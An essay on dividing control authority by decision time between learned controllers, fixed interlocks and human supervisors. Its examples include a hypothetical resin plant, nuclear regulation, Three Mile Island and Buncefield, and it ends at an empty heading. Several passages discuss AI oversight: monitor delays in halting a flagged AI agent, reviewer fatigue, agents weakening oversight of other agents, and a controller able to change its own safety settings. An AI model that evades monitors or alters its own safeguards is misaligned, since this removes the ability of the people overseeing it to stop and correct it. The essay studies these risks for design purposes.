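# Decision time and the division of authority between learned and fixed control

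## The principle and its terms

Many machines combine three kinds of control. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error. A fixed interlock is a rule, set in advance, that forces or blocks an action when a measured condition holds. Human supervisors watch both and can step in. Because the three can disagree, designers have to allot authority, the power to decide which command takes effect. One way is to divide authority by how quickly a decision is needed, so that fixed rules govern the dangers that develop fastest, and learned systems and people share the slower decisions.

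A hypothetical plant makes resin. A learned controller, trained on two years of plant records, sets the flow of raw material into a heated tank, the flow of cooling water, and the path of a robot arm that loads drums. One interlock cuts power to the arm when someone breaks a light beam in front of it. Another closes the raw material valve when the tank gets too hot. A supervisor sits in the control room.

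Suppose a worker reaches towards the moving arm, and only a power cut within 50 milliseconds will stop it short of the worker's hand. No supervisor can react that fast. Suppose instead that a filter is clogging and the cooling water will run short in 5 hours. The learned controller could reasonably cut the feed by itself, since the supervisor has most of a shift to notice and undo the change. If a cooling pump fails and leaves 5 minutes to act, authority is harder to assign. An alert supervisor with a clear alarm could respond in that time, but not one who was still working out what had gone wrong.

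### Three claims

The time-based answer contains three separate claims:

1. Where people cannot respond in time, protection must be automatic.
2. That automatic protection should be fixed, not learned.
3. Learned systems can make the slower decisions, because something or someone can still correct them.

No standard or textbook contains the combination in this form. Its parts come from several engineering fields that addressed different problems. The oldest part is the worry about time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people may lose effective control of a machine simply because they are slow, as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall. He wrote that if an action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to interrupt, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they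 really want, but he did not propose an interlock.

Robotics contributed the idea of layers that run at different speeds. Computer scientist Gal Kaminka's lecture notes in *Robot Control* describe two such designs. One separates layers by how quickly they must respond to their surroundings, and the other separates levels by how long their responses last. Both divide labour between quick reactions and slow planning, which is different from deciding which side prevails in a conflict. Related ideas include the nuclear industry's thirty-minute rule for operator action, the layered "subsumption" robots of the 1980s, and trading halts on stock exchanges.

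When a person has too little time to act, protection must be automatic, but this does not establish that it should be fixed rather than learned. The resin plant could replace its light beam with a camera and a trained network that recognises people, and the network might cut the power just as quickly. European law allows for such devices. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a stricter assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning (text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives as examples an anti-collision device and a vision system that detects humans. The European Commission must add further requirements for high-risk AI in machines by 2 August 2028.

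"Learned" also differs from "still learning". The testing company Intertek (2025) reads "self-evolving" as covering models that stop learning after training. Such a frozen network is still a learned controller because nobody wrote its rules. An argument for automatic protection supports fixed protection only with a further premise, usually that engineers can check a short written rule more thoroughly than a trained network.

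The claim about slower decisions holds only if correction is available. Correction can come from a protection layer, which is a safeguard meant to prevent or limit harm even if the other safeguards fail. It can also come from human review, in which a person examines an action before or after it happens and can stop or reverse it. More time does not guarantee either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a software guard that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and clicks "approve" out of habit, so a dangerous action is more likely to get through. Sending more decisions to a person can therefore make a system less safe.

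### The time inequality

Process engineers use the term "process safety time" for the time available to respond to a danger. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines it as the period from a failure in the process, or in its control system, to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* gives nearly the same definition from IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in process plants. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a definition from a more general standard, IEC 61508, which ends the period slightly earlier, at the deadline for completing the protective action.

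The broader term "time available" means the time from the start of a danger until harm can no longer be prevented. Response time is what a protection needs to detect the danger, decide, act and take effect. The basic requirement is:

detection + decision + action + effect < time available

Suppose the resin tank normally runs at 90 °C. When the pump fails, the temperature climbs by 6 °C a minute, and at 120 °C the reaction sustains itself and nobody can stop it. The time available is (120 − 90) ÷ 6 = 5 minutes, or 300 seconds. The interlock closes the feed valve at 100 °C, which the tank reaches after 100 seconds. The sensor lags by 10 seconds, the logic takes 1 second and the valve takes 4, and the temperature keeps rising for another 60 seconds while the reaction uses up the material already in the tank. The total is 175 seconds, well within the 300 available.

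If a supervisor gets an alarm at the same 100 °C, spends two minutes working out the cause and takes 30 seconds to close the valve, the total time is 110 + 120 + 30 + 60 = 320 seconds, which is too long. With a standing instruction to close the valve first and look for the cause afterwards, the decision might take 30 seconds and the total would fall to 230 seconds with the same pump and tank. Whether people can respond in time therefore depends partly on their alarm, training and instructions.

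The interlock can also fail the test. Its owners may want a higher setting to avoid spurious trips, which are protective actions triggered when there is no real danger. With a setting of 115 °C, the total becomes 325 seconds, which is too long to save the tank.

The inequality has to hold in the worst case, so speed alone is not enough. Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995), in *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*, stressed that a real-time system must be predictably fast enough for its surroundings. In their simulated example, a robot arm packs parts from a conveyor belt. One of its rules takes at most 2.7 seconds to test and carry out, and must run at least every 11.2 seconds so that the arm has dealt with each part before the next arrives. They contrasted such rules with AI planning, where the longest search may take several orders of magnitude more time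 than the average one, so a planner that is usually fast enough offers no guarantee.

The delay may lie outside detection and decision, the stages engineers tend to think about first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run did not end until 2.5 hours after the review began. A faster monitor could have saved a few minutes at most.

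### Exposure before stopping

The inequality suits a danger with one deadline. When harm comes from many small actions, none of them a disaster, the useful quantity is the exposure before stopping, meaning the number or value of harmful actions completed before a halt takes effect.

exposure before stopping = rate of action × response time

Suppose the learned controller begins to add too little hardener while the plant fills 12 drums a minute. A technician's test reveals the fault after 30 minutes, and stopping the line takes another 10. By then the plant has filled 12 × 40 = 480 bad drums. An automatic gauge that stops the line within 10 seconds would limit the loss to two. If the line ran at one drum a minute, the technician alone would limit the loss to 40. A speed limit can therefore make human review workable where a faster alarm would not.

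Wiener gave an early example of the same arithmetic. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsalable stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Making bottles is not a split-second process, and the harm comes from the delay in the owner's information. The formula assumes a steady rate and actions that do not trigger one another, so it understates the harm when one bad action leads to others.

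### Acting first, having the final say, changing the rules

Discussions of human control can easily confuse three questions: who acts first, who has the final say, and who may change the rules. In the resin plant, the interlock acts first when the tank overheats. The supervisor might have the final say on whether to reopen the valve. Perhaps only a safety engineer may change the 100 °C setting.

In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki (2005) presents a scale of automation levels extended from earlier work by Thomas Sheridan. The scale distinguishes acting first from having the final say. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 6.5, which Inagaki added, it acts at once while telling the human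 what it is doing. Inagaki also reports simulations in which the vehicle ahead brakes hard after a driver using automatic cruise control has grown inattentive during a long quiet stretch. A warning alone led to significantly more accidents than automatic braking, whether the car braked at the moment of the warning or after a short wait.

Inagaki's analysis of engine failure during takeoff shows how who should have authority can change within seconds. V1 is the speed by which a pilot must start braking to abandon the takeoff. Inagaki compared the expected loss with the pilot in charge and with the automation in charge, allowing for false alarms and for a pilot who hesitates. If the alarm comes far below V1, the pilot should decide. If it comes too late for either the pilot or the automation to start braking before V1, the automation should decide. In between, neither is always better, so the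 choice depends on more than the time left. When the display gave an explicit "Go" or "Abort" message, the calculated advantage of automation in the latest phase disappeared. In simulator trials, however, some aircraft overran the runway when the pilot kept full authority, and none did when the computer could take over.

Such results are evidence against the rule, common in writing on human-centred automation, that the human must always have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) hold in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* that whether this rule is correct depends on context.

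The power to change the rules gets less attention, although it can undo the other arrangements. A learned controller that could raise the resin plant's trip setting would never need to override the interlock. Under the Machinery Regulation, neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules of safety functions where the change could create a hazard, including during the machine's learning phase. In the robot system of Musliner and colleagues, by contrast, a slow AI planner writes the rules and their deadlines, and a separate subsystem executes them on a guaranteed schedule. These machine-written rules are fixed while they run. A description of a protection as "fixed" should therefore state how long it stays fixed and who or what cannot change it.

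### Verification, reversal and safe states

Authority can be allotted on at least three grounds other than time. One is whether anyone can verify the behaviour. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, scales badly to large learned models. They favour running a learned controller under a monitor, with a simpler verified controller that takes over when the monitor detects a violation. This is a good argument for fixed protection, but it depends little on speed. It would apply equally if the decision could take five hours, and it would no longer hold if the learned component were small enough to verify.

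Written rules such as interlocks also have a weakness, because they cover only the conditions their designers foresaw. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance all the possible action sequences and failures of AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks over many steps.

Another ground for dividing authority is whether people can reverse the harm. If a learned controller misroutes a parcel in 50 milliseconds, someone can put it back on the belt, so the case for a fixed rule is weak. Some slow decisions are much harder to undo. Pistillo and colleagues expect that AI companies may soon let agents approve costly training runs, the deployment of new models, or weaker oversight of other agents. People could take days over each of these decisions, which makes them look suitable for delegation, but the difficulty of reversing them is a reason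 against it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work at all where an agent's actions are irreversible.

The remaining ground is whether the system has a safe state, a condition it can be put into and left in without further danger. For a spinning motor, the safe state is usually a standstill. Analog Devices points out that an aeroplane in flight has no such option. Even on the runway, braking after V1 may cause an accident. The Machinery Regulation does not require an emergency stop device on machines where one would not reduce the risk.

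When stopping is not enough, protection needs something else to switch to. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) requires a backup controller and a condition for switching to it, because an alarm alone is not enough. *Learning When to Act* (2026) gives a small example in which the system predicts a safety-critical angle one step ahead at each step. If the prediction crosses a threshold, a backup formula computed beforehand replaces the learned command. The backup applies an opposing force proportional to the angle, so it reaches its maximum force at an angle equal to that maximum divided by the force applied per unit of angle. The designers set the threshold below that angle so that the backup takes over while it still has force in reserve. Their proof assumes that the machine follows a simplified linear model and that the backup command stays within its limits, and neither assumption may hold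 for the real machine.

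## Nuclear reactors: the thirty-minute rule

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges plants against safety principles, two of which divide authority between automatic equipment and people by time. Both concern safety systems, which are equipment, such as emergency cooling, that comes into use when the ordinary controls are no longer enough. ESS.8 calls for these systems to start automatically in response to all "fast-acting faults (typically less than 30 minutes)", with no human action necessary afterwards. ESS.9 covers faults in which people must eventually help. The plant's owner must show that the safety system can work unaided until they do, and a supporting paragraph sets that period at approximately 30 minutes.

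The rule affects the size of the equipment as well as its logic. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, gives the example of a cooling system with enough water that nobody has to start anything by hand early in an accident.

The thirty-minute figure rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet know what has happened. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators take, which would vary with the fault and the plant. Some protective actions must happen too quickly for a person to perform. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), in *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors 2020* (2021), requires at least one shutdown system that can stop the chain reaction within 4 to 6 seconds.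 The thirty-minute rule also automates actions that a person could physically perform in time but might get wrong.

### When the clock starts

WENRA counts the 30 minutes from the event that starts the accident, while ONR counts them from when the control room receives an indication that the safety system is needed. For many faults the two moments nearly coincide, but if a fault is slow or hidden, the indication can come well after the event.

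Suppose a pipe begins to leak at 12:00 and the first indication reaches the control room at 12:03. Starting the emergency pump by hand takes 4 minutes, and the pump must be running by 12:36. By WENRA's count, the operators may begin at 12:30 and would finish in time, at 12:34. By ONR's count, they may begin only at 12:33 and would finish too late, at 12:37, so the designer would have to make the pump start automatically or gain time another way, perhaps with a larger reserve of water.

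The 30 minutes are a minimum. If analysis shows that the operators need 40 minutes to detect the fault, diagnose it and plan a response, ONR expects the owner to use 40. The period does not restart when new information arrives later in the same accident, but the owner must still show that the operators have enough time for each later task.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives 30 minutes as an example of a minimum for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant, but it expects the analyst to justify the timing for the specific reactor. ONR has no 60-minute rule and adds up the stages instead. If diagnosis in the control room takes 30 minutes, a call to a field worker 5, the walk to a valve 20 and the work on it 15, the total is 70 minutes, which is 10 more than a designer relying on the 60-minute figure would have allowed.

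### Exceptions

ONR allows shorter times where there is little to diagnose. Its example is a crane driver who hears an alarm. The driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop the crane. The resin plant's standing instruction, to close the valve first, saves time for the same reason. At nuclear chemical plants, the response that protects workers may be to make the process safe and leave, which can also take less than 30 minutes.

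Older reactors may depend on faster human action if their owners can show why automation is not reasonably practicable. ONR then expects unmistakable alarms, simple actions, regular training and a margin for uncertainty. The rule does not apply to severe accidents beyond those the plant's designers planned for, because operators may have to improvise. ONR still advises considerable caution about any claim that operators will act quickly and correctly then. It also tells inspectors that time is never the only influence on how operators perform and may not be the main one.

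### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, an automatic system responded in time and operators then turned it down. *The Need For Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979) describes the sequence. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped just after 4 a.m. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, a relief valve opened, and 8 seconds into the accident the reactor shut itself down. The fuel still needed cooling, because fuel keeps giving off heat after any shutdown. The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been signalled to close.

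Two minutes into the accident, as pressure fell, two emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained to keep the cooling circuit from filling completely with water, which would make its pressure hard to control. Steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank that regulates pressure. The operators saw on a gauge that the water level in that tank was rising and mistakenly believed the circuit had plenty. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

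The Commission found that if the operators had left the injection running, the core would have escaped damage despite the open valve. The automatic system had acted in time, but the operators could override it.

The accident also exposed a danger in dividing work by time. The Commission observed that a large pipe break requires an extremely fast reaction, so equipment must handle it, while smaller leaks may develop slowly and depend on people to manage them. Regulators and industry had studied large breaks intensively and neglected small ones, leaving operators to handle the slower accidents with poor training, confusing procedures and a control room not designed for the task. The industry had a warning in 1977, when operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wrongly interfered with emergency injection after a similar valve stuck open. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and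 suffered no serious harm. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to send operators clear instructions, but it had sent none when the accident happened 13 months later.

### Why operators may start a system but not stop it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reacted within days. Its *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued on 5 April, told plant owners to ensure that operators did not override the automatic actions of safety features. On 21 April, *IE Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) amended this flat ban to take account of the strength of the reactor vessel. Another NRC bulletin that month allowed operators to override a safety feature if its continued operation would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the vessel.

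Under Britain's version of the rule, operators must not be able to "negate a correct safety system action", but ONR lets them act within the first 30 minutes to start a safety system early or restore one that is not working properly. It allows this because operators may recognise a danger before the automatic system does, or the automatic system may fail. At Three Mile Island, an operator noticed 8 minutes into the accident that two closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators, and opened them. The Commission concluded that the delay had not significantly affected the outcome, but a complete ban on early human action would have prevented the operator from opening the valves.

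The rule depends heavily on the meaning of "correct". In ONR's reading, a safety system is acting correctly if it is working and a protection signal still demands it, whether or not the operators think the plant needs it. A design that followed the rule would probably have stopped operators from cutting the flow at Three Mile Island, since pressure was still falling. The American exception for the reactor vessel shows the difficulty, which is that a signal for injection could persist after injection had become dangerous. WENRA's requirement is looser. Designers must minimise the likelihood that operators could defeat the protection during normal operation and expected disturbances, but the protection must not prevent operators from taking correct actions in an accident.

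### What automation gains

The NRC identified *Item B-17* in 1978 and evaluated it in 1982 to decide which safety actions at American reactors should no longer depend on operators. The evaluation assumed that automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands. Trained operators were assumed to fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and about once in 1,000 later on.

| Period | Operator failures per 10,000 demands | Automatic failures per 10,000 demands | Failures avoided |
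|---|---|---|---|
| Early, high stress | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Later, lower stress | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Automation therefore cuts failures by a factor of 100 in the early period and by a factor of 10 later. Since it helps in both periods, there must be another reason for leaving later actions to people, such as cost or the need for judgement in situations the designers did not foresee.

Similar rates illustrate why it is safer to let an operator start protection than stop it. If an operator backed up an automatic system and the two failed independently at the early rates, both would fail about once in a million demands. If the operator could instead cancel the automatic action, and wrongly did so once in 100 demands, protection would fail about once in 100 demands, however reliable the machine was. The first figure is optimistic, since one faulty gauge could give both operator and machine a wrong reading.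 Unnecessary starts are also a problem. The NRC's *Issue 8* describes a high rate of spurious or inadvertent emergency injections at American reactors between 1969 and 1980. At reactors of the Three Mile Island type, operators contributed to that rate by routinely starting the pumps by hand after a shutdown.

The NRC also estimated how much radiation risk automation would remove across 143 plants, measured in man-rem, the total dose summed over everyone exposed. It attributed 56,000 man-rem to operator error in the early period and the same amount to the later one. Surprisingly, the estimated saving was smaller in the early period, at 2,800 man-rem against 5,000. The agency had assumed that operators performed 10 per cent of early actions and 50 per cent of later ones, and that automation would take over half of the former and a fifth of the latter. Its results match these sums:

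- Early: 56,000 × 10% × 50% × 99% ≈ 2,800
- Later: 56,000 × 50% × 20% × 90% ≈ 5,000

If this was the method, it probably understated the benefit. The 56,000 man-rem already covered only operator error, so there was no reason to multiply it by the operators' share of all actions. Without that step, and with the risk spread evenly over the operators' actions, the savings would be about 27,700 man-rem in the early period and 10,100 later. Automation would then help most in the early period, as the thirty-minute rule implies.

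The failure rates were assumptions, and the NRC described the uncertainties as very large. It said a more detailed analysis could shift the balance of benefit and cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. It closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, concluding that plants had already dealt with the concern through better training, simulators that matched the individual plant, studies of each plant's weaknesses, and emergency procedures based on symptoms. Such procedures let operators respond to what the instruments show without first identifying the accident. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) had even noted a recent increase in plants that relied on operator actions instead of automatic ones.

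### The American standard

American engineers had tried to write their own time rule, beginning with an American Nuclear Society (ANS) draft called N660. According to an NRC research report, ANS acknowledged in the draft that adequate data did not exist, but that designers and regulators needed guidance. The resulting standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, was first published through the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) in 1984 as *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*. It set time tests to determine whether a plant could leave an action to operators or had to automate it.

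A working group later compared those tests with newer industry data. Its conference paper, *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, reports that the NRC hoped to use the revised standard to settle the question of operator actions. ANS published the revision in 1994 as *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*. It specified the minimum time a design had to allow before its safety analysis could rely on operator action, and included a warning that these minimums did not indicate how long operators actually take. In 1995 the NRC's staff proposed to close B-17 by endorsing this edition. The agency's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended against the endorsement because the standard's technical basis was not available for review, and the staff agreed to consider alternatives to a time criterion.

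The current edition is *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which ANS reaffirmed in October 2024. The title no longer includes the word "design", and the standard now covers methods for identifying, calculating, validating and tracking the time limits on manual actions. The emphasis has moved from deciding whether a person or a machine should act towards checking that people can meet their deadlines.

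### Automatic does not mean fixed

The thirty-minute rule strongly supports the claim that protection must be automatic where people cannot respond in time, but it does not directly support the claim that automatic protection should be fixed rather than learned. A relay, a conventional computer program or a trained network would each satisfy the wording of ESS.8 if it started the emergency pumps.

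Verification rules would also make a trained network harder to approve, regardless of how much time is available. WENRA requires thorough documentation of how engineers developed any computer-based protection system, and an assessment of the system by experts independent of its designers and suppliers. If the owner cannot demonstrate the system's integrity with high confidence, the plant must have a different means of providing the same protection.

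Regulators also keep protection separate from ordinary control. Under WENRA's rules, a failure in a system for normal operation must not affect a safety function. In the IAEA's conservative accident analysis, the analyst must assume that ordinary control systems do nothing to limit the accident. The same assumption would presumably apply to a learned controller running the plant in normal operation, however well it performed. The IAEA expects safety systems to manage alone in the short term and with operators' help in the long term. This leaves the slower decisions to people, so it isn't evidence that a learned system should make them.

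## Chemical plants: alarms, interlocks and learned process control

Britain's nuclear regulator applies one thirty-minute threshold to a wide range of faults. Chemical plants vary too much for a single figure, so their engineers estimate the time available for each hazard. They then ask which protections can act within that time and how often all of them might fail together.

### The layers and their independence

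*Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes a plant's protection layers in the order they respond to a developing fault. The process control system comes first and continually adjusts valves and pumps to hold temperature, pressure and level steady. If it fails, an alarm prompts an operator to step in. The third layer is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. Each of its safety instrumented functions is a fixed interlock that closes a valve or stops a pump when a reading passes the trip point. If all three layers fail, other equipment limits the damage. A relief valve can release pressure before a vessel bursts, and a bund, which is a wall around a tank, can hold spills.

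Together, these layers provide strong protection only if they fail independently. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) requires that no single failure be able to disable two layers. An alarm that takes its reading from the control system's gauge offers no protection against a fault in that gauge. An operator whose mistake caused the problem also does not count as a layer against it, because the fatigue or poor training behind the mistake may still be present.

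In layer-of-protection analysis, which Dow and other chemical companies helped develop in the 1990s, the analyst estimates how often each cause would start an accident and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protective layer fails. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) gives the example of a petrol tank that ships fill 50 times a year, taking 24 hours each time. The tank has three protections against overfilling: an alarm driven by its gauge, a second operator who checks the level by other means, and an automatic trip with its own sensor. Each fails once in 10 demands. A large explosion also requires calm weather (probability 0.03) and ignition (0.8), which together have a probability of 0.024.

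Suppose the gauge sticks once in ten years. This matters only while the tank is filling, which is 13.7 per cent of the time. The expected frequency of explosions from this cause is:

0.1 × 0.137 × 0.024 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 3.3 per million years

The 1 is the alarm's probability of failure, since the alarm depends on the stuck gauge and is certain to fail. An analyst who treated the alarm as independent would enter 0.1 instead and calculate a risk ten times too low.

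| Cause | Occurrences per year | Probability that the alarm fails | Explosions per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks during filling | 0.0137 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Operator lines up the wrong tank | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Operator miscalculates the free space | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Ship delivers too much | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Inlet valve sticks open during filling | 0.0027 | 1 | 0.7 |
| All causes | | | about 22 |

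The target in the example is 0.1 explosions per million years, so the tank needs another layer that fails no more than once in about 220 demands. An analyst who looked only at the worst single cause would have allowed one failure in 60 demands. Chambers took the figures from the range found in real studies and does not recommend them for other plants.

The result depends heavily on how far the analyst trusts the operator. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* recommends at least 0.5 where nobody has reviewed the alarms and shown that they perform acceptably, and sometimes giving the alarms no credit at all. Using 0.5 instead of 0.1 for the three human errors in the table raises the total from 22 to about 94 explosions per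 million years. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies give alarms no credit, while others assume that they cut risk by a factor of up to 100.

### Process safety time

A layer earns its place in the calculation only if it can act in time. Process safety time, the process engineers' name for the time available, has a simple estimate:

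process safety time = (hazard limit − set point) ÷ rate of change

The set point is the reading that triggers the alarm or trip. Akintoye and Harrow use the equipment's design limit as the hazard limit because the exact point at which a vessel would burst is uncertain.

They applied the method to a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. It normally runs at 0.6 barg (0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure), trips at 0.9 barg and has a design limit of 5.3 barg. In their simulation, a valve at the top of the column closes and traps the vapour, so the pressure rises. Assuming it rises by 0.5 bar a minute, the process safety time is (5.3 − 0.9) ÷ 0.5 = 8.8 minutes.

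Akintoye and Harrow cite industry guidance that an operator needs at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. With only 8.8 minutes, an interlock must act. This conclusion does not depend much on the assumed rate of pressure rise, because the operator would have 20 minutes only if the pressure rose more slowly than 0.22 bar a minute. The simulated column left the operator far less than 20 minutes, as did two other hazards at the same plant, an overheating compressor and a column losing its liquid.

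Some guidance asks for less than 20 minutes. Bridges accepts a little over 5 minutes for a response from the control room and a little over 10 for one in the plant, provided the response takes no more than half the process safety time. Half of the column's 8.8-minute process safety time is 4.4 minutes, so it would narrowly fail this test too. A column with 12 minutes would pass this test for a control-room response but fail the 20-minute one, so the choice of guidance can decide whether a person or an interlock has authority.

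### When the clock starts

IEC 61511 defines process safety time as starting when a failure occurs. Akintoye and Harrow quote this definition but measure from the set point. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, also measures from the trip point, because it may be impossible to establish when the original failure occurred.

In the resin plant, the difference could mislead a designer. The tank reaches the interlock's setting 100 seconds after the cooling pump fails, so the interlock has only 200 of the 300 seconds. If the designer fits a slow valve, the interlock might need 250 seconds from that setting to take full effect. The design would appear safe when measured against the 300 seconds in the standard's definition, but the tank would be lost 50 seconds before the interlock took full effect.

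Ed Marszal, a member of the committee responsible for IEC 61511, used a similar cooling failure to explain the problem on a January 2025 podcast from the consultancy Kenexis. After the pump stops, the coolant keeps flowing for a while, and the reactor and then the metal sleeve around the thermometer take time to warm up. Marszal said the committee planned to base the requirement on a new term, "maximum equipment response time", which counts only from the moment the sensor itself reaches the trip point. The trade magazine PTQ (2025) keeps the older term but splits it into the time before the trip point and the time left for the interlock. It puts the typical lag of a thermometer sleeve at 5 to 40 seconds, which could use up much of a short deadline.

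### Using only half the time

A common rule of thumb is that an interlock should need no more than half the process safety time. Dearden explains the margin as an allowance for ageing. Valves stick and sensors foul, so if an interlock uses half the time when new, its response time can double before it fails to protect the plant. Doubling over ten years means slowing by about 7 per cent a year, compounded.

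Dearden considers the rule "somewhat arbitrary" because it takes no account of the equipment. For valves and sensors in clean service, he suggests allowing for the response time to grow by 2 per cent a year. It would then grow by 22 per cent over ten years, so a new interlock could safely use about 80 per cent of the available time. In a dirty service where the response time grew by 10 per cent a year, it would reach 2.7 times its original length over the same period, and an interlock that initially used half the available time would become too slow.

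Marszal rejects the rule and asks only that the interlock be faster than the deadline. His firm usually specifies a response time of 10 seconds: one for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. On the distillation column, that is about 2 per cent of the time available, so it would make no difference whether the rule applied. The rule matters more for a very large valve, which may take 30 seconds to close, or for a compressor running too fast, where the interlock may have to act within a second or two.

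### The cost of stopping needlessly

Designers do not set every trip point close to normal operation to gain time, because this would cause spurious trips. An unnecessary shutdown can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Burns & McDonnell's *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* (2018). Risknowlogy's *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL* gives companies an example scale on which the most expensive trips cost between 20 and 50 million euros each.

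A needless, or spurious, trip also creates a safety risk, because the plant must then shut down and start up again. Emerson, which sells safety equipment, says in *Making refinery safety a top priority* that 20 to 30 per cent of process safety incidents happen during startups and shutdowns, which take up less than 10 per cent of a typical refinery's time. If both figures are right, an hour of startup or shutdown has at least two to four times as many incidents as an hour of steady running. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to state a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function, as The Petro Solutions' *What is the Spurious Trip?* explains.

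Designers can reduce spurious trips by requiring sensors to agree. In one of Bridges's examples, an inlet valve closes only when two level sensors both read high. This keeps one faulty sensor from stopping the plant, but it also lets one stuck sensor prevent a necessary trip. Bridges also argues for using people where time allows, partly because an operator can recognise a false alarm and keep the plant running.

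Another approach is to delay the interlock. PTQ describes a refinery steam system in which losing steam could set off a cascade of other shutdowns. Engineers used simulation to justify a lower trip setting with a time delay, which gave the control system a chance to bring the temperature back down after a mild fault before the interlock acted. The interlock still acts if the controller fails, so this design works only where the process safety time is long enough for both.

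### Buncefield

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London after both its alarms and independent interlock had failed. The times here come from *Buncefield*, a 2011 account of the causes by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards. The tank had been filling since the previous evening. At 03:05 its gauge stuck, and the displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling. All three high-level alarms took their readings from that gauge, so none sounded. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37. The vapour exploded just after 06:01, when more than 250,000 litres had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, none fatally, and the fire burned for five days.

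A separate switch near the top of the tank should have closed the valves automatically. It had a lever for testing, and a padlock was meant to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The installers thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering and left it off, so the lever was free to drop and the switch could not work.

The supervisors had 2 hours and 32 minutes between the gauge sticking and the overflow, far longer than any guidance says an operator needs, but they had no sign that anything was wrong. They also could not easily work out when the tank would fill, because another site controlled the pipeline. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. At the lower rate, 900 cubic metres of free space would fill in 98 minutes, and at the higher rate in 60. The emergency stop button on their screen had never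 been connected.

The same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and the same managers failed to follow up faults in either. A layer-of-protection analysis could still have multiplied their failure probabilities, because the gauge and the switch were separate devices. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The regulators observed that staff relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, but had to fall back on the gauge because the switch often failed. Supervisors also routinely used the alarms as the signal to stop filling, which made a protection layer part of ordinary control. The containment bunds also leaked at their joints, and fuel and firefighting foam reached the groundwater.

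The Process Safety Leadership Group, made up of regulators and industry specialists, responded in 2009 with *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. The group said that overfill protection should preferably be automatic, and physically and electrically separate from the gauge. It also said that alarm levels should leave enough time for the worst combination of filling rate and human response, including hesitation by operators who fear criticism for stopping a delivery. It thought operators were unlikely to be suitable as part of any overfill protection rated above the lowest safety integrity level, which covers systems that fail on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands.

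The limit on operators is a reason to automate that has little to do with speed. Chambers's tank takes 24 hours to fill, but it needs a protection layer that fails no more than once in about 220 demands, and a person would probably not be that reliable even with hours to spare.

### Learned control at two plants

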